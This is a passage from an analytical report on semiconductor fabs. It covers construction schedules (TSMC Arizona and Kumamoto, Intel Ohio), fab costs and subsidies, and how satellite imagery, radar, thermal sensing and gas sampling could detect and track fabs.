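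The figure of 736 days is an average for the Americas as a whole over three decades, though TrendForce repeated it as the US average. The US average rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s, while the number of new projects fell from 55 to 22. VerWey suggests that permits are part of the reason the US is slow, but they cannot explain much of this increase, because VerWey counts days only from the start of construction. Loss of practice is a better explanation. Exyte's Herbert Blaschitz says Taiwanese drawings leave out half of what a Western contractor would expect, because the crews do the same work every day. Taiwanese crews also work around the clock.

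Southeast Asia is the slowest region in VerWey's table but the second fastest, after Taiwan, in Exyte's. This is partly because Exyte leaves out tool installation and covers only Singapore and Malaysia, where sites are ready in advance. The quick American fabs of the 1990s also pull down the average for the Americas. US fabs in the 2010s took an average of 918 days, compared with Southeast Asia's long-run average of 781. The four Southeast Asian fabs built for at least 100,000 wafer starts a month averaged 720 days.

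Size alone does not seem to slow a project much. China built 32 fabs in that largest class, more than the rest of the world combined, and they took 655 days on average. VerWey cautions that foreign companies such as Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC own most of China's large advanced fabs, so the average reflects their experience as well as that of Chinese builders.

### TSMC in Arizona

The stages can go differently from fab to fab, even at a single site with one owner, such as TSMC's in Phoenix. TSMC chose the site in 2020 and now has five fabs finished or under construction there.

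| Arizona fab | Construction starts | Tools start to arrive | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | April 2021 | December 2022 | Late 2024 |
| Second | By December 2022 | Second half of 2026 | Planned for third quarter of 2027 |
| Third | April 2025 | Planned for September 2027 | Planned by the end of the decade |
| Fourth | Early work by April 2026 | No date | No date |
| Fifth | 4 December 2026 | No date | No date |

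The first building went up quickly. SemiAnalysis recorded that TSMC held a ceremony for the arrival of tools in December 2022, 20 months after groundbreaking, which was faster than Exyte's figure of 24 months for American construction. In July 2023, TSMC said it lacked enough skilled workers to install the equipment and postponed production from 2024 to 2025. It then recovered some of the time and reached volume production in late 2024, almost two years after the first tools arrived and about three and a half years after groundbreaking. TechPowerUp gives the time from groundbreaking as nearly five years, but that is right only if the count starts with the announcement in 2020.

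At the second fab, most of the delay came before the tools arrived. TSMC (2022) had started construction by December 2022 and expected to produce 3 nm chips there in 2026, but later moved the date to 2028. In January 2026, Focus Taiwan (2026) reported that TSMC had brought production forward to the second half of 2027 because American customers wanted chips sooner, and in October Wei narrowed this to the third quarter. The structure was complete in 2025, but Chen (2026), in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, dated the arrival of tools to the fourth quarter of 2026, although Tom's Hardware had listed the fab as already receiving them in June. On either date, TSMC expects to reach volume production roughly a year after the tools arrive, about half the time the first fab needed. The whole project will still have taken more than four and a half years, which suggests that TSMC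 was timing it to match demand. When an analyst asked in July about the schedule for further fabs in Arizona, Wei said it would "depend on the market situation".

An air permit allowed TSMC to start the third fab sooner than planned. Phoenix Business Journal's *TSMC breaks ground on third Arizona fab; Commerce Secretary visits Phoenix site* (2025) reported that the company talked to the US government about speeding up approval. Chen expects tools in September 2027, 29 months after groundbreaking. Focus Taiwan reported that tools would be installed at this fab in 2026, but that date matches the second fab and probably refers to it.

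Phoenix Business Journal's *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix* (2026) confirmed in April that early work had begun on the fourth fab. In July, Chen still described the work as site preparation. The fifth fab has no production date. If it keeps to the third fab's schedule, its tools will start to arrive around May 2029, and volume production is unlikely before 2030.

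### Kumamoto and Ohio

TSMC's first fab at Kumamoto, in Japan, is the usual example of a fast project. Builders started in April 2022 and worked around the clock. TSMC opened the plant in February 2024 and began volume production that December, 32 months after groundbreaking. The first Arizona fab took almost a year longer. The comparison slightly favors Kumamoto, because it makes older kinds of chips, at 12 nm and above, on processes that TSMC had run for years. Even so, Kumamoto took 13 months longer than VerWey's Japanese average of 584 days. The older data therefore look optimistic for a large fab today, at least when measured to volume production.

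Construction of the second Kumamoto fab has gone less smoothly. TrendForce reported in October 2025 that it had begun. By June 2026 it had apparently stalled, but in October Wei said the project was on course for volume production in 2028.

Intel broke ground on a fab project near Columbus, Ohio, in September 2022 and hoped to start production in 2025. It first moved the date to the end of 2026. In February 2025 it delayed the project again, expecting to finish the first fab in 2030 and start production in 2030 or 2031, between seven and nine years after groundbreaking. Intel said it wanted to match its spending to demand, and at the time it was short of both money and outside customers. Nothing about the site explains such a long delay. Owners can delay a fab almost indefinitely, so average construction times reflect their decisions as well as how fast builders can work.

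### The shortest credible schedule

From groundbreaking, an experienced company copying a process it already runs needs about two years to make its first production wafers and about three to reach full output. These are the lower ends of Wei's ranges. Exyte's 13 months of construction in Taiwan, plus the eight months left for tools, suggest that 21 months is possible. In October 2026 TSMC announced another 3 nm fab in Tainan, with volume production due in the first half of 2028, 15 to 20 months later. That period starts at the announcement, not at groundbreaking, and TSMC may have prepared the site beforehand. The company already has power, water, suppliers, trained staff and convertible 5 nm tools in Tainan.

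A government could speed up construction by waiving permits, and an owner with enough money could put more crews on each shift, but they can do much less to shorten the last part of the schedule. Tools have to arrive and work before the process can run from end to end. Each complete test then takes about three months, so two rounds take about half a year, however many people are available.

For a company without TSMC's position, construction is unlikely to be the slowest step. China can build a large fab in under two years but cannot buy EUV scanners, and a new American or Japanese producer has to compete for them with customers who planned their orders years ago. A company that still needs to develop a manufacturing process has to wait even longer. Rapidus, even with IBM's technology, allowed five years from its founding to volume production.

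## What a fab costs

A leading-edge fab costs roughly $20 billion to $30 billion. Exyte puts the machines inside it, known as tools, at over 80% of the capital cost, which is over $16 billion for a $20 billion fab. The rest pays for site preparation, the shell, the cleanroom and the plants that supply power, purified water and gases. The cleanroom and utility plants usually cost more than the concrete and steel around them.

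Tool prices differ little between countries because the same few companies sell to everyone, but construction prices differ a lot. Exyte says construction costs at least 50% more in the West than in Asia, and can cost twice as much in the US as in Taiwan. If construction is 20% of the total cost of a fab and its cost doubles, the whole fab costs 0.8 + (2 × 0.2) = 1.2 times as much, which matches Exyte's estimate of a 20% premium. If construction costs only 50% more, the premium is 10%.

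### Scanners and generations

The EUV scanner is the most expensive tool in a fab. ASML sold 44 of them in 2024 for about €8.3 billion, an average of about €190 million each. Trade reports have since put the standard model at about $220 million and the newer High-NA model, whose larger optics print finer features, at about $380 million.

EUV scanner prices are going up. *ASML signals pricing power and a two-year capacity sprint* (Hsiao, 2026) reported that ASML's executives told investors in July that they had room to charge more. TSMC has resisted. *ASML's planned Low-NA EUV machine price hikes reportedly frustrate TSMC* (Shilov, 2026) said the increases could cost TSMC billions, because it has planned its expansion around the standard model. *ASML迎來EUV設備擴產潮 高產能機型與High-NA進一步推升平均售價* (DIGITIMES, 2026) reported that the average price is also rising because ASML is selling faster machines and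 more High-NA ones. Memory makers are also buying EUV scanners for HBM, so TSMC has more competition for them.

Even so, EUV scanners are a modest part of a fab's cost. If each wafer needs 20 EUV exposures and each scanner can make 60,000 exposures a month, a fab that starts 25,000 wafers a month needs nine scanners. At $220 million each, they cost about $2 billion, an eighth of the $16 billion spent on equipment. A 10% rise in their price would add $200 million, or 1% of the cost of the whole fab. The other seven eighths of the equipment money pays for DUV scanners, etchers, deposition tools, inspection equipment and the rest of the line.

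Each new generation has made capacity more expensive. The table uses the minimum sums TSMC announced for two of its Taiwanese fabs and, for the latest nodes, 2023 estimates from the consultancy International Business Strategies. None of these figures is adjusted for inflation.

| Node | Fab | Cost | Wafers a month | Cost per wafer of monthly capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 nm | TSMC in Taichung, announced 2010 | $9 billion | 100,000 | $90,000 |
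| 5 nm | TSMC in Tainan, announced 2018 | $17 billion | 83,000 | $200,000 |
| 3 nm | Consultancy's estimate | $20 billion | 50,000 | $400,000 |
| 2 nm | Consultancy's estimate | $28 billion | 50,000 | $560,000 |

The price of a fab tripled over these generations, but the price per unit of capacity rose about sixfold, mainly because newer processes use more layers. McKinsey's *Semiconductors have a big opportunity* gives about 40 mask layers for a 65 nm process and up to 110 for 5 nm or 3 nm. Every wafer goes back through the tools for each extra layer, so a fab needs more tools to finish the same number of wafers.

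TSMC's planned spending per fab in Arizona is similar. NIST, the US agency that administers the CHIPS Act grants, lists capital spending of more than $65 billion for the first three fabs there, at 4 nm, 3 nm and 2 nm, or about $22 billion each. In July 2026, the Arizona Commerce Authority, a state agency, gave a figure of $100 billion for four more fabs at 2 nm or beyond, or $25 billion each, though TSMC says the money also covers some packaging.

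### Why a fab has to stay full

Chipmakers usually write tools off over about five years, counting a fifth of the purchase price as a cost each year. Suppose a hypothetical fab has $16 billion of tools and processes 25,000 wafers a month. The tools cost $3.2 billion a year, spread over 300,000 wafers, so the tool cost per wafer is about $10,700. If customers use only half the fab's capacity, the yearly charge stays the same and the tool cost per wafer doubles to about $21,300. Trade reports in 2025 put TSMC's price for a 3 nm wafer at around $20,000. At that price, the half-used fab would lose money even before its owner paid for materials, power or staff.

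The fab in the example is expensive for its size, so its charge per wafer is high. With the table's 2 nm estimate and tools at 80% of the fab's price, the charge is about $7,500 a wafer when the fab is full and $15,000 when it is half full. Running half full doubles the charge per wafer whatever the fab's price, which explains why McKinsey finds that the industry typically needs to use more than 75% of its capacity to be economically viable.

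A small fab has the same problem even when it is busy. It needs at least one of every kind of tool, and a spare for many of them, because one breakdown can stop the line. A fab that starts 1,000 wafers a month would use a single EUV scanner for only a third of the time the scanner is available. Developing the process also costs about the same whether the fab makes 1,000 wafers a month or 100,000.

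Tools keep working after the five years are up, which favours companies that started early. The McKinsey Global Institute, the consulting firm's research arm, points out that a company opening a 28 nm fab today must compete with Asian producers that wrote off most of their tools years ago. Those producers also sold their first 28 nm wafers when the node was new and prices were high.

### Lifetime costs and the American premium

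Tools dominate the purchase price of a fab, but over its life the owner also pays for materials, power, repairs and staff. The McKinsey Global Institute calculated the average cost of a wafer over the life of a Taiwanese fab that makes 400,000 wafers a year at 28 nm. Its cost comes to roughly $3,000, which gives these approximate sums:

| Cost | Share | Per wafer |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | About 35% | $1,050 |
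| Materials, such as blank wafers, gases and photoresist | 25% | $750 |
| Construction | 10–15% | $300–450 |
| Utilities | 10–15% | $300–450 |
| Maintenance and labour | The remaining 10–20%, with labour under 10% | $300–600 |

The proportions are very different at the leading edge, where TechInsights' *TSMC'S True Cost* (2025) attributes well over two thirds of TSMC's cost per wafer to equipment and less than 2% to labour. The difference matters because analysts disagree about how much more it costs to make chips in America, and much of that disagreement arises because they are considering different kinds of fab.

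The highest estimates are for older nodes. McKinsey finds that a US fab for mature logic chips costs about 10% more to build, after subsidies, and up to 35% more to run than one in Taiwan. Construction labour costs four or five times as much per hour in the US as in Asia. McKinsey also puts direct labour at about 30% of a US fab's costs. That share is so far above the other two estimates that McKinsey's cost total probably excludes depreciation on the tools.

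The McKinsey Global Institute does not publish a single figure for how much more a fab costs in the US than in Taiwan, but its numbers imply a gap of 25 to 50%. Construction makes up 10 to 15% of the Taiwanese cost and at least doubles in the US, which adds 10 to 15 percentage points. That increase accounts for 30 to 40% of the gap. Labour accounts for about half, and roughly three quarters of the labour difference comes from higher American wages. Electricity narrows the gap, because it costs 40% less in the US than in Taiwan.

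TechInsights arrives at a much lower figure for TSMC, estimating that a wafer made in Arizona costs less than 10% more than the same wafer made in Taiwan. Its cost model covers individual tools and process steps, and it sells access to the model to chip designers who want to negotiate with their foundries. It finds that American labour costs about 200% more, but labour makes up 2% of the total, so tripling it adds only four percentage points.

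A 20% premium on the fab and a premium of under 10% on the wafer can both be right, because a building lasts much longer than the tools inside it. Writing off the same illustrative fab's $4 billion construction cost over 20 years adds about $670 to each wafer, compared with $10,700 for tools. Doubling the construction cost would raise the combined charge by only 6%. The owner would still have to find the extra $4 billion at the start, and interest on it would widen the difference in wafer cost somewhat.

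TSMC's accounts suggest that the present cost gap is wider than TechInsights' model implies. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, was 66.4% in the third quarter of 2026 (黃, 2026, *台積電財報》Q3稅後純益達7,630億、EPS 29.43元 2奈米營收占比來到8%*), so production cost about 34 cents per dollar of revenue. If overseas wafers cost 10% more and sold at the same price, moving all production overseas would lower the margin by about 3.4 points. TSMC expects its overseas fabs to lower it by 3 to 4 points over the next few years (EconoTimes, 2026, *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion U.S. Chip Expansion*), even though most of its output will still come from Taiwan.

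New fabs that are still filling up probably explain most of this. They spread the full charge for their tools over few wafers, in Taiwan as well as in Arizona. 三立新聞網's *台積Q3法說／毛利率稀釋 黃仁昭說明* (2026) reports that early 2 nm production is also holding down the margin. TechInsights itself allows for a much larger premium on the first fab at a new site with an inexperienced workforce. An American premium of around 10% per wafer is plausible for an established fab making AI chips at full capacity. McKinsey's 35% is a better guide to older chips, where wages matter more.

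### How to read an announced investment

TSMC's Arizona project has grown in steps, and each total includes the ones before it:

| Date | Announced total | Plan |
|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | $12 billion | One fab |
| April 2024 | More than $65 billion | Three fabs |
| March 2025 | $165 billion | Three more fabs, two packaging plants and a research centre |
| July 2026 | $265 billion | Four more fabs, with further packaging |
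| 4 December 2026 | $265 billion (TSMC) or $365 billion (White House) | Groundbreaking for the fifth fab |

The two totals for December come from a speech. In Phoenix, C.C. Wei announced another $100 billion of investment and joked that every meeting with President Trump cost him that much. Trump then said the total had gone from $265 billion to $365 billion. 愛傳媒's *魏哲家笑稱每次見川普都要增加1千億美元投資 川普順勢稱台積電要投資3650億美元* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, twice used the $265 billion figure in his own speech, then corrected himself after Trump whispered in his ear.

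TSMC denied the increase the same day. Reuters' *TSMC says it has not increased investment in Arizona factory* (2026) quotes the company as saying its official investment "remains US$265 billion". A spokesperson said Wei had meant the $100 billion he announced in July. The White House stood by $365 billion when Reuters asked, and repeated it in a release the next day, according to EconoTimes' *Trump breaks ground on TSMC chipmaking expansion in Arizona* (2026). TSMC would have to spend the money, so $265 billion is the figure to use.

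The US Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (July 2026) calls the $265 billion "total planned investment" and credits the increase to a trade deal that the US and Taiwan reached in January. Both sides in such a deal have a reason to announce a large sum early. TSMC describes six of the fabs as current plans and says it intends to build the later ones, but TechSpot noted that it gave no construction timetable for those. TSMC's capital budget for 2026 is $60 billion to $64 billion. At that rate, $265 billion would equal more than four years of its worldwide capital spending.

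Approvals are a better guide to how much money has moved. TSMC's board first authorises a payment to its American subsidiary, as it did with $20 billion in May 2026. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC allocates $20 billion to Arizona expansion* explains that this gives managers the right to use the money. Taiwan's government must then clear the payment. It had cleared $24 billion by September 2024, according to the Taipei Times (2024). Focus Taiwan's *TSMC wins approval for US$20 billion investment in Arizona unit* (2026) reported that it cleared the $20 billion in July 2026, bringing the total to $44 billion. That is 17% of the announced sum. Actual spending could be lower, because clearance comes before the work, or higher, because the subsidiary can also draw on loans, grants and its own sales.

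TSMC's CHIPS Act award consists of a $6.6 billion grant and up to $5 billion in loans. The grant covers about a tenth of the $65 billion plan it supports. Tax relief is worth more. Taiwan News reported in 2025 that TSMC could claim a tax credit of up to 25% of its qualifying investment in Arizona, and Congress raised the credit to 35% that year. According to Taiwan News, TSMC received $4.82 billion in subsidies from the US, Japan, Germany and China over 2024 and 2025. That averages $2.4 billion a year, or about 4% of its capital budget for 2026.

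A large subsidy can offset a region's higher costs. Germany is paying about half the announced cost of a TSMC joint venture in Dresden, the European Semiconductor Manufacturing Company. When the McKinsey Global Institute added a similar subsidy to its model of a German fab, the lifetime cost of a wafer fell from about $4,000 to $3,000, close to the cost in Taiwan.

### Who can pay

TSMC can pay for its fabs out of profit. It earned NT$763 billion (about $24 billion) after tax in the third quarter of 2026, according to 黃, which is roughly enough to build one 2 nm fab. Samsung could also fund one from its memory business. Intel could not easily do so without outside money, which is partly why its Ohio project has been delayed so long.

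Several companies that do not make chips could also afford a fab. The largest American cloud companies each spend more than $25 billion a year on data centres, and Nvidia could pay for a fab from its profits. They have preferred to buy chips from TSMC, which spreads the cost of its tools over many customers. Musk's companies are the exception with Terafab, but they may end up paying for a plant that someone else runs. 信報財經新聞's *台積電第三季多賺68% 正評估德州建廠可能* (2026) reports that TSMC has sent a team to assess sites in Texas and is open to building alone or with a partner, but that Wei insisted TSMC would have to operate the fab.

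A state can accept losses that would ruin a company. It would have to pay the purchase price plus running costs. If tools make up two thirds of the cost of a wafer, the other costs in the illustrative fab come to about $5,300 per wafer, or $1.6 billion a year at full output. Construction and five years of operation would then cost about $28 billion, or under $6 billion a year. More than a dozen states spend over $20 billion a year on defence. The US, China, Japan, South Korea, Germany, Saudi Arabia and several others could pay for such a fab without any commercial return.

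Some governments already fund fabs on terms that no private investor would accept, as Japan does with Rapidus. China goes further. According to McKinsey, its government buys tools and leases them to fabs at no cost. Those fabs avoid the largest item in the price of a wafer and lose little money when a production line is empty. McKinsey estimates that subsidies make a Chinese fab up to 40% cheaper to build than a Taiwanese one and up to 20% cheaper to run.

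AI chips also make an underused fab easier to justify, because each chip is worth so much. Suppose a wafer holds 60 large dies, 70% of them work, and each GPU needs two. The wafer then yields 21 GPUs. In the illustrative fab, the tools cost about $500 per GPU at full output and about $5,000 at a tenth of capacity. Nvidia's leading GPUs sell for tens of thousands of dollars. A foundry that makes phone chips could not survive at a tenth of its capacity, but a government that wanted AI chips and could not buy them might accept a tool cost of $5,000 per GPU. It would still have to obtain the tools and reach that yield, and China has so far been unable to get EUV scanners or TSMC's process with money alone.

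## What a fab shows from outside and what satellites can read

A government that accepts losses on a fab still has to build a very large factory and supply it with power, water and gases. Neighbours, visitors and satellites can see much of this. But other industries leave almost all the same traces, so an observer has to find several of them in one place before concluding that a building is a fab.

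### The traces and what else leaves them

| Trace | Size at a large fab | Other sources of the same trace |
|---|---|---|
| Building | 40,000 m² of cleanroom in a typical large fab; TSMC planned 160,000 m² on 42 hectares for the first three phases of Fab 18 | Display-panel factories, data centres, warehouses, battery plants |
| Electricity | About 120 MW on average at TSMC's first Arizona fab | Data centres, aluminium smelters, electric steelworks |
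| Water | About 18 million litres a day at the same fab, before recycling | Display-panel factories, paper mills, power stations |
| Gas plant | Tall columns that separate nitrogen from air; one plant supplies most of the bulk gas at CXMT's Hefei site | Steelworks, refineries, chemical plants, display-panel factories |
| Waste heat | Nearly equal to the electricity, so about 120 MW in Arizona, at low temperature | Data centres and other plants with large cooling systems |
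| Fluorinated gases | Probably tonnes to tens of tonnes of nitrogen trifluoride (NF3) a year | Display and solar-cell factories; aluminium smelters for carbon tetrafluoride (CF4) |
| Construction workforce | About 12,000 people at TSMC's Phoenix site in 2023 | Refineries, power stations, large data centres |

TSMC says its first Arizona fab needs 2.85 GWh of electricity and 4.7 million gallons of water a day. That electricity would supply about 100,000 American homes, twice as many as in VerWey's comparison. Nearly all of it turns into heat, and cooling towers remove most of that heat by evaporating water. Evaporating a kilogram of water takes about 2.4 megajoules, so 120 MW of heat, equal to the fab's average power use, would evaporate 50 kg a second, or 4.3 million litres a day. In cool weather the vapour condenses into white plumes visible in ordinary photographs.

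Power use alone does not identify a fab. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has up to 286 MW of AI computing equipment, according to *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026). That is more than twice the average load of the Arizona fab. Like fabs, data centres and smelters run day and night.

The equipment around a building is more informative than its size. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, analysts recognise a data centre by its large, flat-roofed hall, substation, rows of backup generators and banks of cooling fans. A building of the same size with only lorries and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse. A fab also has a substation and cooling equipment, but it usually has fewer generators for its size and needs a gas plant,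 chemical tanks, water-treatment basins and exhaust stacks. However, the substation may be indoors in hot, dry countries, and power cables can run underground anywhere.

A fab's neighbours can help to identify it. *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026) describes the cluster that the city of Hefei built up around CXMT's memory fab. Guanggang runs the gas plant on the site, and two packaging and testing firms, Peyton and Xinfeng, are separated from the fab by no more than a street or a wall. Xinfeng gets over 99% of its revenue from CXMT. The packaging plants look like ordinary industrial buildings from above, so an analyst needs company records to know that they belong to the cluster.

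Display-panel factories are the hardest buildings to tell apart from fabs. Like fabs, they have huge cleanrooms, use large amounts of purified water and nitrogen, and clean their deposition tools with the same fluorinated gas. An analyst's correct identification of a display factory can also become outdated if the building is later converted to do work for AI chips, as TSMC's LCD factory in Tainan was.

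### Whether exhaust gases lead back to one plant

Fabs use NF3 to clean deposition chambers and CF4 to etch films. Burners and other abatement equipment destroy most of the unused gas, and the rest escapes. Both gases stay in the atmosphere for centuries or longer, so background stations can measure them far from any factory.

To find where the gas came from, researchers use a weather model to trace the path of the air in each sample, then calculate which map of emissions best reproduces all the measurements. Arnold and colleagues (2018), in *Inverse modelling of CF4 and NF3 emissions in East Asia*, did this with data from Gosan, a station on the South Korean island of Jeju. They estimated South Korea's NF3 emissions in 2015 at 600 tonnes, give or take 70. For CF4 from China, which is further away and has many aluminium smelters, the estimate was 4,300 tonnes, give or take 2,700. They could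 also locate hotspots within South Korea because the station is nearby.

A distant station can therefore attribute these gases to a country, and sometimes to an industrial district, but not normally to one plant. Sampling closer to the plants could do much better. If 20 plants had shared South Korea's 600 tonnes equally, each would have emitted 30 tonnes a year, or about a gram a second. In a steady wind of 5 metres a second, a standard plume calculation gives several parts per billion at ground level a kilometre downwind, over a thousand times the global background of a few parts per trillion. At 100 km, the plume would add only about as much as the background and would probably have mixed with emissions from other plants.

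An air sample taken near the fence could therefore tie NF3 to a particular site, provided that no display or solar factory was upwind. Satellites can't do this, because those that locate individual industrial plumes look for methane and carbon dioxide, which industry emits in far larger quantities. A low NF3 reading would not rule out a fab, because good abatement equipment can destroy nearly all the NF3.

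### Photographs and radar

Three kinds of satellite sensor are useful for watching fabs. Optical sensors record reflected sunlight, radar records the echoes of its own microwave pulses, and thermal sensors record the infrared that warm surfaces give off. A sensor's resolution is the length on the ground that one pixel covers.

| Sensor | Example | Resolution | How often it can image a site |
|---|---|---|---|
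| Optical | Sentinel-2 (free) | 10 m | About every 5 days |
| Optical | Planet Labs' daily survey | About 3 m | Nearly every day |
| Optical | Best commercial satellites | 30 to 50 cm | On order, often within days |
| Radar | Sentinel-1 (free) | About 20 m | Every 6 to 12 days |
| Radar | Best commercial satellites | 50 cm or better | On order, day or night |
| Thermal | Landsat 8 and 9 (free) | 100 m | About every 8 days |
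| Thermal | VIIRS weather sensors (free) | 742 m or more | Every night |
| Thermal | SatVu's HotSat-1, in 2023 | 3.5 m | On order, day or night |

A cleanroom building of 40,000 m² covers 400 pixels in a Sentinel-2 image, enough to follow its outline during construction. Analysts need finer images for the equipment around it. According to the Federation of American Scientists, they can recognise the main features of a data centre at 50 cm, but usually need images sharper than 30 cm to see the small fans on air-cooled chillers clearly. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. One image of TSMC's 8-square-kilometre site in Phoenix would cost between about $120 and a few thousand dollars, which newspapers and research groups can afford.

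Optical images are most informative before the roof goes on. A sharp photograph taken then could show the dense grid of columns under the cleanroom floor, which most warehouses and data centres don't need. Once the building is closed, analysts have to rely on what is built around it and on its roof.

Analysts can also use a series of images to check a builder's announcements. The Federation of American Scientists compared images of two data centres, Khazna's in Ajman in the United Arab Emirates and xAI's Colossus in Memphis, with the companies' statements. It found inconsistencies between the statements and the activity on the ground, and concluded that official timelines and permits are not enough on their own. The delay of at least four years at Intel's Ohio fab suggests that chipmakers' schedules need the same check.

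Cloud is the main weakness of optical imagery, especially in southern China and Taiwan. Radar works through cloud and at night. A radar satellite combines echoes from many points along its path, which gives it the resolution of a much larger antenna. Steel frames, cranes and tanks return strong echoes. Analysts can also compare the exact timing of the waves from two passes to find ground that machinery has disturbed in between and to measure how far a surface has moved.

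Engineers at a satellite factory in Wuxi told Xinhua's *Across China* (2026) that their radar satellites detect ground movement of about a millimetre, day and night. The concrete in a large fab weighs about 1.4 million tonnes, so the ground beneath it may settle by a measurable amount, though builders often use piles to prevent this. Settlement would confirm that the building is heavy but would not identify it as a fab.

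Frequent coverage is also becoming cheaper. The Wuxi factory can make more than 150 satellites a year and finishes one in 20 to 25 days, compared with the three to six months a custom-built satellite used to take. Four of the six satellites it completed on 13 June 2026 carry radar. Government reconnaissance satellites take sharper pictures than commercial ones, but sharper pictures of a fab's roof still don't show what is inside.

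### Heat, and a test on uranium plants

Thermal sensors may be able to show whether a plant is running, and they do this well for hot industries. *Global Satellite Monitoring of Exothermic Industrial Activity via Infrared Emissions* (2023) used weather satellites to catalogue about 20,000 industrial heat sources in 143 countries, with a record for each going back to 2012. Two thirds were gas flares at oil and gas fields, and the rest included steel mills, landfills and cement works. d'Aspremont, Ben Arous and colleagues (2023) used daily infrared images to judge whether each of more than 500 cement plants was operating, and the resulting index tracked the cement and construction industries better than the usual indicators.

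Fabs don't appear as a category in the catalogue because they are too cool on the outside. The catalogue's sources burn at roughly 800 kelvin (about 500 degrees Celsius) or more and expose their heat to the sky. A fab has hot furnaces too, but they are small, well insulated and indoors, so the outside of the building is close to the temperature of the air.

Uranium enrichment plants are a better comparison, because they too are large, power-hungry buildings whose output matters to an arms agreement. *Monitoring Large Enrichment Plants Using Thermal Imagery from Commercial Satellites* (Bernstein, 2001) tested the method on the Portsmouth gaseous diffusion plant in Ohio. Gaseous diffusion pumps uranium gas through thousands of barriers and uses about ten times as much energy as centrifuges for the same amount of enrichment. The plant's three process buildings covered 11 to 13 hectares each.

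Plant records made the test possible. Portsmouth produced weapons-grade uranium until November 1992, then switched to reactor fuel. By 1994 its operators had shut down 85 to 90% of the stages in Building 326, which had done the last part of the enrichment. Bernstein used two Landsat images, from February 1991 and March 1994, converted the infrared readings into roof temperatures, and compared the roofs with their surroundings and with each other.

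In 1991 the three roofs were 11 to 12 degrees Celsius warmer than the scene average, and in 1994 they were 18 to 22 degrees warmer. Bernstein concluded that a satellite can very likely recognise a working diffusion plant in clear weather for most of the year. Neither image shows the plant shut down, so the evidence is partly indirect. The sun can also warm the roof of an empty building by as much as 10 to 15 degrees, so Bernstein calculated the two effects separately and found that activity inside would add at least 5 degrees even in summer, and usually 10 to 15.

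The result for Building 326 was less certain. It was 0.6 degrees cooler than Building 333 in 1991 and 4 degrees cooler in 1994, which fits the shutdown. But the supplier had smoothed the images, which could account for about 2 degrees of the difference, and a small change in how well one roof emits infrared could account for another 2 or 3. The wind also differed between the two days, and a breeze of 6.7 metres a second can cool a roof by about 15 degrees. Bernstein therefore judged that the method might detect the shutdown of a single building, but that subtler changes, such as rearranging the stages inside a building, would be undetectable at virtually any resolution.

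Bernstein found about 200 images of Portsmouth taken over ten years, but only 50 were clear and complete enough to use. He thought five a year was still enough, because restarting part of a diffusion plant takes months. The same is true of a fab, where installing and testing the tools takes at least half a year.

A fab is a harder target than Portsmouth because its cleanroom is cool. Bernstein's heat balance shows how much harder:

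(K/d)(Tᵢ − Tᵣ) = C(Tᵣ − Tₐ) + εσ(Tᵣ⁴ − Tₐ⁴)

The left side is the heat that flows up through the roof from the space below, at temperature Tᵢ. The right side is the heat that the roof, at Tᵣ, loses to still air at Tₐ and by radiation (with temperatures in kelvin). K is the conductivity of the roof and d its thickness, which together let through 5 watts per square metre for each degree of difference. C is 10 watts per square metre per degree, ε is the roof's emissivity of 0.9, and σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant. Bernstein assumed 60 degrees Celsius under the Portsmouth ceiling. A cleanroom is at about 22 degrees, which gives very different results for the same roof:

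| Outside air | Diffusion plant roof compared with the air | Fab roof compared with the air |
|---|---|---|
| 4 °C | 14 °C warmer | 5 °C warmer |
| 15 °C | 11 °C warmer | 2 °C warmer |
| 35 °C | 6 °C warmer | 3 °C cooler |

Landsat can measure temperature differences of about a degree under good conditions, so a fab's roof might stand out on a winter night. It would not stand out in a Taiwanese summer, and modern insulation would shrink the difference further. Even a clear reading would be little help in estimating production, because operators keep a cleanroom at the same temperature whether the line is full or idle. A fab may also be too small to detect reliably, since a 40,000 m² building covers only four pixels in the thermal images of the current Landsat satellites and Bernstein suggested a minimum of ten.

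Most of a fab's heat leaves through its cooling towers, so they are the place to point a finer sensor. A row of towers 50 m long and 10 m wide would cover about 40 pixels at 3.5 m resolution. SatVu's *Economic monitoring* presents HotSat-1 images at that resolution, which show which turbines were on at the Yokohama power station in Japan and warm water flowing into the sea from the Kori nuclear plant in South Korea. HotSat-1 worked for only about six months in 2023, and SatVu's examples include refineries and mines but no fabs. Similar images of a fab could probably show when its cooling plant first started up, and later whether the site had shut down. A half-empty production line would be hard to recognise, because the cleanroom fans, pumps and idling tools keep using power.

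*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists remote sensing as a way to detect undeclared data centres and chip plants, and calls infrared particularly promising for data centres. The case for remote sensing is much stronger for data centres. A data centre turns electricity into computation, so its cooling equipment gives a rough measure of its computing capacity. Cottier and Bye used satellite images and Huawei documents to work out that Horinger has about 7% of the capacity of the Colossus 2 data centre in Tennessee. A fab could use the same power and give off the same heat whether it made many good chips or very few.

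### From cleared ground to production

| Stage | Optical images | Radar | Thermal images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearing and earthworks | Site area, new roads and start date | The same, through cloud | Almost nothing |
| Foundations and frame | Column grid, cranes, workers' car parks | Growth of the steel frame | Almost nothing |
| Closed shell and fitting out | Roof equipment, substation, gas and water plants | New metal equipment, settling ground | Utility plants starting up |
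| Tool installation and testing | Deliveries and fuller staff car parks | Vehicle activity | Cooling towers in regular use |
| Production | Steam plumes, steady traffic, extensions | Extensions | A steady heat load, or a complete shutdown |

The early stages of construction are the easiest to date. An observer who sees the site cleared and the frame going up can expect an experienced company to start production about two years after groundbreaking, and other companies to take longer. Once the roof is on, progress is harder to judge because the work that decides whether the fab succeeds happens indoors. For example, crates delivered to the site could hold lithography scanners for an advanced line or etchers for an old one.

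### Huawei's neighbours at Guanlan

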